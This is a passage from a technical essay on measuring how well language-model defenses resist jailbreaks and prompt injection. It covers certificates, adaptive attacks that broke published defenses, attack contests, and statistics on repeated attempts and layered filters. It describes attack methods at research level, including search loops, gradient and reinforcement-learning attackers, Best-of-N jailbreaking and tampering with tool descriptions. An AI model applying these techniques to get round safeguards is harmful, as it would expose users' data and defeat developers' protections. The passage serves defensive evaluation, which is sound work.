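With β = 0.1, even a perfect original score of 1 guarantees a score of only 0.01 after two tokens are changed and 0.0001 after four. To certify anything, the researchers had to let the detector flag prompts with scores as low as 0.000046. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 in a set of representative cases, the average certified radius fell to zero.

With GPT-4o as the detector, the certificate covered changes to about two tokens on average. Better mathematics could not have extended it much on these short prompts. The researchers estimated by hand that changing about three well-chosen tokens would remove the harmful meaning, and a good detector should then no longer flag the prompt.

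Attackers don't limit themselves to two tokens, and the researchers' own attack in the same work added 20. Rando and colleagues explain that small changes were a sensible limit for images because an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog hasn't fooled a classifier that answers "dog". Jailbreaks have no such natural limit, because a model should refuse dangerous help however someone asks for it.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes a certificate for a different set of attacks, in which the attacker adds a short piece of text to a harmful request. Its method, erase-and-check, deletes parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. If the filter recognizes the request without the added text, the attacker can't hide it this way, because one of the checked versions will have that text removed. Covering longer additions requires more checks, which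 take time and cause more false alarms on safe prompts. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request until the filter no longer recognizes it.

Some certificates also depend on measured success rates. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and goes by the majority of the responses. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least *k* of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two open models and found that the ASR declines gradually instead. For one model and attack method, they fitted the curve

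ASR(*k*) = 0.292 × e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013,

which never falls below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after *k* changes. On this curve, an ε of 5% requires six changes.

That is more realistic, but the researchers estimated ε from attacks generated by existing programs and assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the random changes. They note that another attack method would need a larger *k*. The proof from ε to the final guarantee may be sound, but ε is an average over sampled attacks, so the certificate doesn't bound what a new attack could do.

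### Is 99% a failing grade?

Without a useful certificate, a developer has to decide how much weight to give a low average attack success rate. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", gives it little: "In application security, 99% is a failing grade." If 1% of attacks get through, an attacker will look for one of those. Willison was responding to an article in *The Economist* that recommended the methods of Victorian engineers, who overbuilt their bridges because they couldn't trust the iron. He mostly agreed with this as a way to build software on language models, but not as a way to secure it. Overbuilding a bridge allows for flaws that occur by chance, but an attacker searches for weaknesses deliberately.

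Willison (2025) suggests a structural alternative in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data to an attacker, and removing any one of them rules out that kind of theft.

In a public challenge in 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and make it reveal a secret. The assistant's prompt included rules against injections, such as never running commands from emails. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and every attempt failed. Willison (2026) accepted that developers had made injections much harder, but still advised against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. The result supports both points. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 6,000 would put an upper bound of 0.05%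 on the average success rate. But participants made only three attempts each on average, so the challenge did little to test what a persistent attacker could achieve.

The worst-case attack success rate over all possible inputs is often useless for comparing defenses. It is probably close to 100% for most current models, with or without a good defense, since Rando and colleagues found that worst-case security had barely improved even as average attacks became harder. A developer who looked only at this rate would have no reason to add a defense that stops nearly all attackers.

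Real attackers also tend to know less than the attackers in worst-case tests. Chen and colleagues tested a defense that reminds the model to behave responsibly. With this defense, Llama 3 refused 98% of harmful requests when the researchers had optimized their attack against the undefended model, but 0% when they had optimized it against the defended one. They warn against concluding that such defenses are useless, because most attackers can't optimize against the defended model. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether defenses could be broken, not how hard it was. A developer therefore can't infer from their results how many real attackers would succeed.

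Whether average-case or worst-case robustness is the right measure for a system depends on what its attackers do. If they mostly copy old jailbreaks from the internet and give up when these fail, the average success rate over a sample of circulating jailbreaks will predict their success fairly well. If they can see the result of each attempt and revise it, they can search for one that works, and the average will underestimate their success. Someone using a jailbreak can do this because they see the model's reply. Someone who hides an injection in a web page may never learn whether it worked, but can often practice first on their own copy of the same assistant.

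It also matters whether attackers share what they find. Suppose 1,000 pupils each try one trick on the homework tutor, chosen at random from 1,000 tricks of which only one works. On average, one pupil gets a finished answer. If that pupil posts the trick in a group chat, all 1,000 can get finished answers the next evening without becoming any better at attacking. The same applies when a threat model includes only novices, as in the misuse case by Clymer and colleagues. If experts publish reusable jailbreaks, the developer has to test against those too, because novices will have them.

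## How adaptive attacks broke published defenses

Premise 2 requires the attacks in a test to resemble future attacks, or to be at least as strong. Researchers have checked this many times, first for image classifiers and later for language models, by taking a defense that did well in its developers' tests and attacking it with more effort. The defenses usually did far worse the second time, although a few held.

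### Image classifiers

An adversarial image looks normal to a person but contains small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. By 2017 several groups had built detectors for such images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. One caught 98.5% of adversarial images when the attacker didn't know about it. When the attacker took it into account, every attack succeeded, with changes to the images only about 10% larger. Against tailored attacks, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Six also did much worse than expected against a generic attack that ignored the detector, so some of the developers had tested with weak attacks.

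Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to push the classifier towards a mistake. Some defenses make the gradient useless, on purpose or by accident, so the usual attacks fail even though images that fool the classifier still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found this problem in seven of nine defenses from a major 2018 conference. They worked around it and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the six resized and padded every image at random. Its developers' best attack had left it with 32.8% accuracy, and they had called a more thorough attack "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran a more thorough attack and reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

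The other two defenses performed as their developers had claimed. The better one was adversarial training, which generates new adversarial images throughout training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. It was still hardly secure, with 47% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs.

By 2020 nearly all new defenses came with adaptive tests, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reduced the accuracy of thirteen defenses below what their developers had claimed, even though almost all had been through such tests. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Developers had often tested a new defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. The developers of twelve of the defenses agreed that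 the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

A developer's statement that a defense has passed an adaptive test is fairly weak evidence, because the people who built the defense usually ran the test, and they probably have little motivation to keep attacking it after their first attempts fail.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues thought testing had got worse when the field moved to language models. Developers were mostly using fixed lists of old jailbreaks and injections, or running generic attack programs without adapting them. In October 2025 the group published attacks on twelve defenses, and the work later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference.

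The twelve defenses belong to four families. Three defenses use prompting. Spotlighting marks parts of the input so the model can tell trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds text optimized to prevent harmful replies. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text.

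The last two defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and treats the input as an attack if the model fails. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, the instructions for those calls probably came from the text it was reading.

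All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidates, scores how well they do, keeps the promising ones and uses them to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- A gradient method changed the text piece by piece, using the model's internal calculations. They used it only on RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trained an attacking model to write better attacks, with 32 sessions of five rounds for each target.
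- A search program had a language model rewrite the best candidates, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- People wrote attacks by hand in a public contest.

For each defense, the researchers picked the attack methods they thought most likely to work. Their attackers' access ranged from the full model weights to only the model's final output. The reinforcement-learning attacker also received the methods section of the paper describing the defense, and the search program could see how confident a detector was. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring.

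Most of the defenses failed. The attack success rate (ASR) reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The ASR against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the attackers could redirect the model to their own task about as well as they could without the defense. Against MELON running on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the ASR was 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defense and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

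These headline figures depend a lot on the underlying model. The table gives results for three models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email and travel booking. In each cell, the first figure is the ASR of the benchmark's static attack and the second is that of the search program. MetaSecAlign has its own column because it is a specially trained model and can be combined with the other defenses.

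| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MetaSecAlign 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 5% → 96% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 4% → 99% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 6% → 94% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 4% → 95% | 0% → 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 4% → 82% | 0% → 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 64% | 0% → 49% |
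| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 84% | 0% → 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini was safe and that all seven defenses were equally good, but the search program broke between 47% and 81% of the scenarios. Spotlighting's 1% is less impressive than it looks because it comes from MetaSecAlign, which let through only 5% of the static attacks on its own. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the static rate from 30% to 28%.

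On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting still reduced the adaptive ASR from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses make a model no more robust, which fits the first two columns better than the third. They expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%.

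### The contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. The organizers disguised the models' names and didn't say which agents had defenses.

The contest and the search program had 29 scenarios in common. Together, the human contestants broke all 29, while the search program broke 69% within its 800 queries. That comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on a scenario and the program got a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two each broke a smaller share than the program.

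Most submissions failed. With MELON in place, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model, although participants still produced 69 working injections. The success rate per submission can also be a misleading measure of a defense. In one challenge, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the PromptGuard detector and 9.3% without it. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, and the two versions were probably attempted by different people, with different skill and persistence.

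### How much of the damage comes from adapting

Adaptive attacks are often stronger in general, so if a weak static attack succeeds 5% of the time and a strong adaptive one 90% of the time, some of the difference may have nothing to do with the defense. To separate the two effects, a tester can compare attacks optimized against the undefended system with attacks optimized against the defended one, as Chen and colleagues did on Llama 3.

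Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, ran this comparison for two of the eight defenses they attacked. They used 100 test cases and agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Ordinary injections succeeded 56% of the time on undefended Vicuna and 9% on undefended Llama. After the researchers optimized the injections against each defense, they succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense on both models. Llama therefore did much worse with a defense against the optimized injections than without one against the ordinary injections, mostly because the optimized injections were much stronger.

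The comparison isolates the effect of adapting an attack to the defense. One defense rejects text that reads like gibberish, as optimized attacks often do. Attacks optimized without regard to this filter succeeded in 24% of cases on Vicuna, and attacks optimized to evade it succeeded in 76%. The other defense has a model paraphrase the untrusted text before the agent reads it. Adapting to the paraphraser raised the ASR from 53% to 79% on Vicuna and from 8% to 54% on Llama. The paraphraser protected Llama against a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade it, but most of that protection disappeared once the attacker adapted.

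Zhan and colleagues gave their attackers full access to the models, the defenses and the prompts, which real attackers rarely have. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later tested attackers who could only watch what the defended agent did and revise their injections. It compared the most successful static attack on each defense with the most successful adaptive one. Averaged over the defenses, the ASR rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one small model, and by 11.5 percentage points on another. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had looked strongest in static tests. This loss of protection is serious, but smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found.

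### Defenses that came with adaptive tests

Some developers now run this sort of attack on their own defenses and publish what gets through. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the AI search company Perplexity that limits what an agent may do during a task. Before the task starts, a language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as who may receive an email. The system adds limits based on how agents handled similar past tasks, including how many tool calls they made. An ordinary program then checks every tool call and blocks any that break a firm rule. If the agent is unusually active but breaks no firm rule, the program prompts it to reconsider.

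The researchers gave their attackers a description of RATION and up to 200 runs of the agent per task. After each run, the attackers could see everything the agent had done and every time RATION had intervened. The attackers used PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising one attack, and a search program modeled on the one by Nasr and colleagues.

*Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to help with some kind of work. The defense, SkillSonar, is itself a skill that has the agent check each sensitive action against the user's request. After finishing SkillSonar, the researchers gave an attacker three rounds to revise the malicious skills to get past it.

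| Defense and attack | ASR without defense | ASR with defense | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATION, static | 42.3% | 6.4% | 85% |
| RATION, PAIR | 64.5% | 12.0% | 81% |
| RATION, search | 42.2% | 15.7% | 63% |
| SkillSonar, static | 48.2% | 10.4% | 78% |
| SkillSonar, three adaptive rounds | 45.1% | 22.9% | 49% |

The rows use different sets of attacks, so the last column supports only rough comparisons. Both defenses lost some of their protection but kept much of it. Yang and colleagues say that SkillSonar is not robust to all adaptive attacks, and three rounds is a short test. SkillSonar also depends on the agent consulting it. When the researchers installed it without explicitly telling the agent to do so, the ASR on static attacks was 40.0%.

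Every successful attack on RATION by the two iterative methods worked by altering the descriptions that tell the agent what its tools do, which RATION's threat model assumes no attacker can change. In one case the agent correctly looked up an internet bill of $75.89 and then told the user that the total was $80. RATION checks tool calls but not what the agent says, so it had nothing to block. Du and colleagues added a safeguard that restores the original descriptions and ran both attacks again from scratch against the improved system, and the ASR fell to 1.2%.

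That is one of the better results so far, but it has limits. The adaptive tests covered only telecom tasks, one of the benchmark's 14 areas. RATION's static ASR was 6.4% in telecom, compared with an average of 16.5% across all areas, so adaptive attacks might well succeed more often elsewhere. An operator who lets an agent load tools from strangers also can't assume that the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The same work reports higher ASRs for other defenses, but it measured them by replaying attacks built for RATION, and attacks designed for those defenses would probably succeed even more often.

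### What else has held up

The models themselves have become harder to attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), researchers used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to attack a range of models. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most robust target, resisting 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% at the largest budget. The search program by Nasr and colleagues had broken every scenario on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically within about 13 queries. The two tests differ, so the gap between their figures doesn't measure the improvement, but there has clearly been progress. Gemini 4 Argon's ASR was 13% at one budget and 34% at the other, so an adaptive ASR needs to be reported with its query budget.

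Some defenses that don't rely on a model's judgment have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations by planting secrets in a model's instructions and attacking it with a program that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only one that never leaked, in 15,000 attacks, was a filter in ordinary application code that checked each response before the user saw it. Such a filter suits a developer who can specify in advance what must not get out, such as a password. It would be much harder to write one for dangerous advice, which can take any form.

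Nasr and colleagues left out one promising group of defenses because their attacks were certain to fail against it in most of the selected scenarios. In these designs, such as CaMeL, the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection can't add a step to the plan. The researchers also warned that such designs suit only some tasks. Du and colleagues tested CaMeL with GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo. It reduced the static ASR from 62.5% to 0.2%, but the agent completed only 42.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.0% without the defense. With CaMeL, the agent completed no tasks on a benchmark that requires agents to change their plans as they go.

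In mid-2026, it was still unclear whether these outside controls survive a determined attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing CaMeL and a similar system, Progent, against attackers who know the policy. It warns that if these defenses also fail, the field will have repeated its earlier mistake.

### Objections to adaptive tests

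Critics can reasonably object that the attackers in these studies have more resources than real ones. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) raised an early version of this objection for image classifiers. It examined whether defenses that fail against an attacker with full access might still work against one who can only send queries. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already argued against artificial limits on an attacker's computing power. They wrote that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues take a similar view.

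The amount of work an attack takes can matter a great deal to a safety case, because a novice has far less time and computing power than a research team. This difference matters more for gradient methods, which can require an enormous amount of computation. One common version makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries to optimize one short piece of text. The difference matters less for the search program, because many real attackers could make as many queries as it needs. When the program succeeded, the median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110 depending on the model and defense, and the program usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

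The feedback attackers received in these tests seems a bigger problem than their budgets. The contestants watched the agent think, and the attackers in the RATION tests saw each intervention, but someone who plants an injection on a web page may see nothing. Testers can address this by giving attackers only the feedback they would have in practice. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) does this for attackers trying to extract an application's hidden instructions. These attackers can't compare the output with the original instructions, so the researchers tested some who practiced on other applications' known instructions and others who had to guess from the visible reply whether they had succeeded. A developer who limits feedback this way in testing should also show that real attackers can't practice on their own copy of the product.

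Another objection is that these studies mostly test defenses one at a time, while developers combine them. Zhan and colleagues accept this as a limitation and think combinations could be stronger. Nasr and colleagues are less hopeful, since their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined, and *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had found that combining weak image defenses didn't make a strong one.

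The researchers in the older studies probably didn't pick easy targets. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers to propose detectors. The 2018 study covered every defense at the conference that claimed to resist attackers with full access, except two with mathematical proofs. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses for variety, but they did so before attacking them and published all thirteen results. Nasr and colleagues also chose for variety, and most of their twelve are research prototypes or small detectors, so we can't infer from their results what share of all defenses would fail. Their results are even weaker evidence about a large developer's full system, which includes account bans and human reviewers, and attacks on deployed classifiers have sometimes taken far more effort.

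There is probably some publication bias too, because a failed attack makes a less exciting paper. The attackers were also more skilled than those in most threat models. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all four of the main studies from 2017 to 2025. However, the agent studies got similar results without him.

Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they broke may still improve robustness if implemented well and tested properly. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors a useful but limited part of a defense, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. A developer can cite this benefit in a safety case if the threat model includes a justified estimate of how many of the expected attackers are unsophisticated.

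### How far to discount a static result

Developers can't estimate an adaptive ASR by multiplying the static one by a fixed factor, because the results are too scattered. Search roughly doubled RATION's ASR, from 6.4% to 15.7%, and three rounds of revision roughly doubled SkillSonar's. But on GPT-5 Mini, a static ASR of 0% corresponded to adaptive ASRs of 47% to 81%. If attackers can adapt, a developer should treat a low static ASR as roughly a lower limit on the ASR they will achieve. It gives almost no information about the upper limit.

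An adaptive test can also be too weak. Besides their two iterative attacks, Du and colleagues wrote one by hand for RATION and didn't revise it. It succeeded 0.6% of the time, less than a tenth as often as the static attacks. Someone who had tried only that attack could truthfully have reported an adaptive ASR of 0.6%. *MINE* (2026), which presents a defense that removes injected passages from documents, has a similar weakness, because the researchers tested the defense with one attack that they had designed themselves with full knowledge of the method. MINE did best in that test, and two of its rivals reached a low ASR only by throwing away the document, which left one of them answering 6.2% of questions correctly. But most of the thirteen image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues later examined had also passed this kind of test.

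*RAISED* (2026) trained agents to resist prompt injections and then ran a published attack program against them. In most configurations the program never had even a partial success, so it had no successes to build on to improve its attacks. The researchers could have reported this as an excellent score, but they left it out, wrote that a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness, and claimed robustness only to static attacks.

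To use a failed attack as evidence that a defense works, a developer has to show that the attacker was competent. The simplest check is to run the same attack with the same budget on the undefended system, and on a defense already known to be weak. If the attack breaks both but fails on the new defense, the failure is evidence for the new defense. The developer can then make a limited claim, such as that attackers who know RATION's design and get 200 observed runs per task succeed on 1.2% of telecom tasks, as long as nobody can alter the tool descriptions. The developer would need another test to make a claim about attackers with 2,000 runs or a better method.

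## Repeated attempts and layered defenses

Premise 3 is that a developer can use a measured attack success rate to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds over many attempts or against several layers of defense. Both estimates usually involve multiplying probabilities, which is correct only if failures are independent. In AI systems they usually aren't. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the chance that an attacker succeeds by trying repeatedly and underestimates the chance that an attack gets through every layer.

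### Trying again

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes *k* attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. A defense that stops 99% of attempts would therefore probably fail against anyone who keeps trying for an afternoon.

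But a defense could also have an ASR of 1% because it always fails on 1% of tasks and never on the others. The homework tutor might give away the answer to one exercise in a hundred to anybody who asks, and never give away the other 99. A pupil who wants one of those 99 answers won't get it, however many times they ask. The table shows three defenses that all have an ASR of 1% on a single attempt.

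| How the defense fails | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every task, 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| On one task in ten, 10% of the time | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| On one task in a hundred, every time | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per task can't distinguish these defenses. For an attacker who only repeats the same kind of attempt, the top row is the worst case, because any variation between tasks lowers the curve. A developer who knows only the average can therefore use the formula as an upper bound, provided the average is accurate and the attacker doesn't learn from failures. To get a tighter bound, the developer needs to measure how success grows with the number of attempts.

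### What measured curves look like

Some developers now publish prompt injection success rates for different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Assuming independence is therefore nearly right for ten attempts but far too pessimistic for a hundred, presumably because some of the cases were much harder to break than others.

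The setting matters at least as much as the number of attempts. In February 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4.6 with separate results for different settings, which VentureBeat summarized. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the ASR was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. (These last two percentages are what 11 and 8 successes out of 14 would give. If the test had that few scenarios, the safeguards protected only three of them, which could be luck.)

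In a later comparison of four developers' safety documents, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how the attack success rate for prompt injections rose with repeated attempts. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. It has since reported a similar measure for jailbreaks, a strict count for GPT-6 Astra in which the model must avoid giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts.

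Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The ranking of models can change as the number of attempts increases, so readers should check how many attempts such a comparison allowed.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues described a method called Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker makes small random changes to a request and submits new versions until one works. The attack success rate rose steeply with the number of versions, and the pattern was regular enough that a tester might be able to estimate the rate for larger numbers of attempts without running them all.

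Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the pattern by giving each harmful request its own chance of success. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts *N*,

ASR after *N* attempts ≈ 1 − *C* × *N*^(−α),

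where the constant *C* depends on α and β. With α = 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts reduce the share of requests that remain unbroken by a factor of 2.5. A smaller α means that more of the requests are nearly impossible to break, so extra attempts help the attacker less.

The researchers made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and predicted the attack success rate after 1,000. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the independence formula and averages the results, was off by 12 points. Its errors come from requests that succeed very rarely. A request that succeeds one time in 200 has a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts, in which case the simpler method predicts that it never will. Within 1,000 attempts,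 it almost certainly would.

They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it, and after 1,000 attempts they had broken 93% of requests, against 75% for ADV-LLM. A tester who dropped the random changes after a single round would have missed the attack that was stronger over repeated attempts. The ranking of two defenses could change in the same way.

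These predictions apply to an attacker who draws new attempts from the same source. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted parameters may change if the set of requests, the attacker, the model or the judge changes.

### Attackers who learn between attempts

An attacker who studies each response can succeed more often than the independence formula predicts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) describes 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees the earlier responses, while the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. The attack success rate was between 0 and 1% on the first round and between 8.3% and 19.0% after 15 rounds, depending on the defender.

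At a first-round success rate of 1%, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed at most 14% of the time. The 19.0% therefore suggests that the attackers' later attempts were better than their first ones. A developer who tested only one round would have seen almost no successes, and could not have predicted the later figures by applying the formula to that result.

The averages also hide large differences between scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 had an overall ASR of 8.3% and GPT-5.4 had 11.1%, but in one scenario the ASR was 60% for Opus and 7% for GPT-5.4. The 60% has a confidence interval of 36% to 80%, so the gap is probably real. An attacker who could choose the scenario would succeed against Opus much more often than the average suggests. Three attacking models together also found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

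Attack success can level off after a few attempts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests. The strongest attack program, which revised its requests in response to refusals, succeeded on 11.5% of them against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. Most successes came in the first one or two revisions, and further revisions added little.

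That is good news for a developer if the remaining requests are hard to break, but it could also mean that this attack program had run out of new attacks to try. The strongest program was set to go only three steps deep, so its results can't show what a more patient attacker would achieve.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

A deployed model also receives far more requests than any test contains. If each of *n* requests has its own chance *p*ᵢ of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is

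1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

The probability that at least one attempt succeeds can be large even when every *p*ᵢ, the probability that attempt *i* succeeds, is tiny. For example, 100,000 independent requests, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, give a 63% chance of at least one success.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate this risk before release. They estimate the probability that each request works, whereas testers usually record whether it worked. This probability can be above zero even for a request that the model refused every time in the test. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases, and extend the trend.

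In a simplified example, the most effective request in 100 has a success chance of about 10^−6, and the most effective in 1,000 has a chance of about 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. On the trend that Jones and colleagues use, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, so the best request in 10,000 has a chance of about 0.2% and the best in 100,000 about 1.7%. The developer can therefore forecast that the best request in 100,000 will work about one time in 60, even if no request worked during testing.

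The researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in each test. When they forecast the risk from 90,000 requests using 900, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts of the most effective request, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities underestimated it 72% of the time.

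In a safety case, a factor of ten could still determine whether a system meets its risk limit. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that takes little compute. A smaller experiment counted any response that contained a key piece of harmful information. Its forecasts of whether the best request would work more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

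The researchers tested the method only on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation. They also assumed that deployment requests come from the same distribution as test requests, but acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their requests to the model. The method is therefore a good way to extrapolate results from static attacks to a larger number of requests, but it can't show how often adaptive attacks would succeed.

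### When many users' attacks succeed together

The formulas so far have treated different users' attempts as independent. That assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, because it can work for everyone who has it.

If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of getting dangerous help from a model, ten will succeed on average. If their attempts are independent, the number will usually be between 4 and 16. Their success might instead depend entirely on whether somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. If there is a 1% chance of that, the average is still ten, but the developer faces a 1% chance that all 1,000 succeed.

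Partial correlation also matters. If the correlation between any two users' outcomes is ρ, the variance of the number of successes among *n* users is

*n* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

With 1,000 users and *p* = 1%, the standard deviation of the number of successes is about 3 if ρ is zero and about 32 if ρ is 0.1. An average ASR is enough to estimate the expected number of successes, but a risk limit like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched, for events with at least 1,000 deaths, depends on how likely the extreme outcomes are. The probability of a universal jailbreak depends on how hard it is to find one, which the ASR doesn't measure. Correlation between users can also help the developer, because one fix may stop all of them.

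### Adding another layer

Developers often put several defenses in a row so that an attack has to get past all of them. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.25%. But if the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With ρ = 0.4, both filters miss about 2.2% of attacks, nearly nine times the figure for independent filters. The second filter still cuts the misses by more than half, but it helps much less than its own 5% miss rate suggests, because it misses 43% of the attacks that the first one missed.

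Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with programs written in several versions, the approach that Butler and Finelli later examined. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether the versions would fail independently. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the researchers ran them all on a million test cases. Individual versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case much more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

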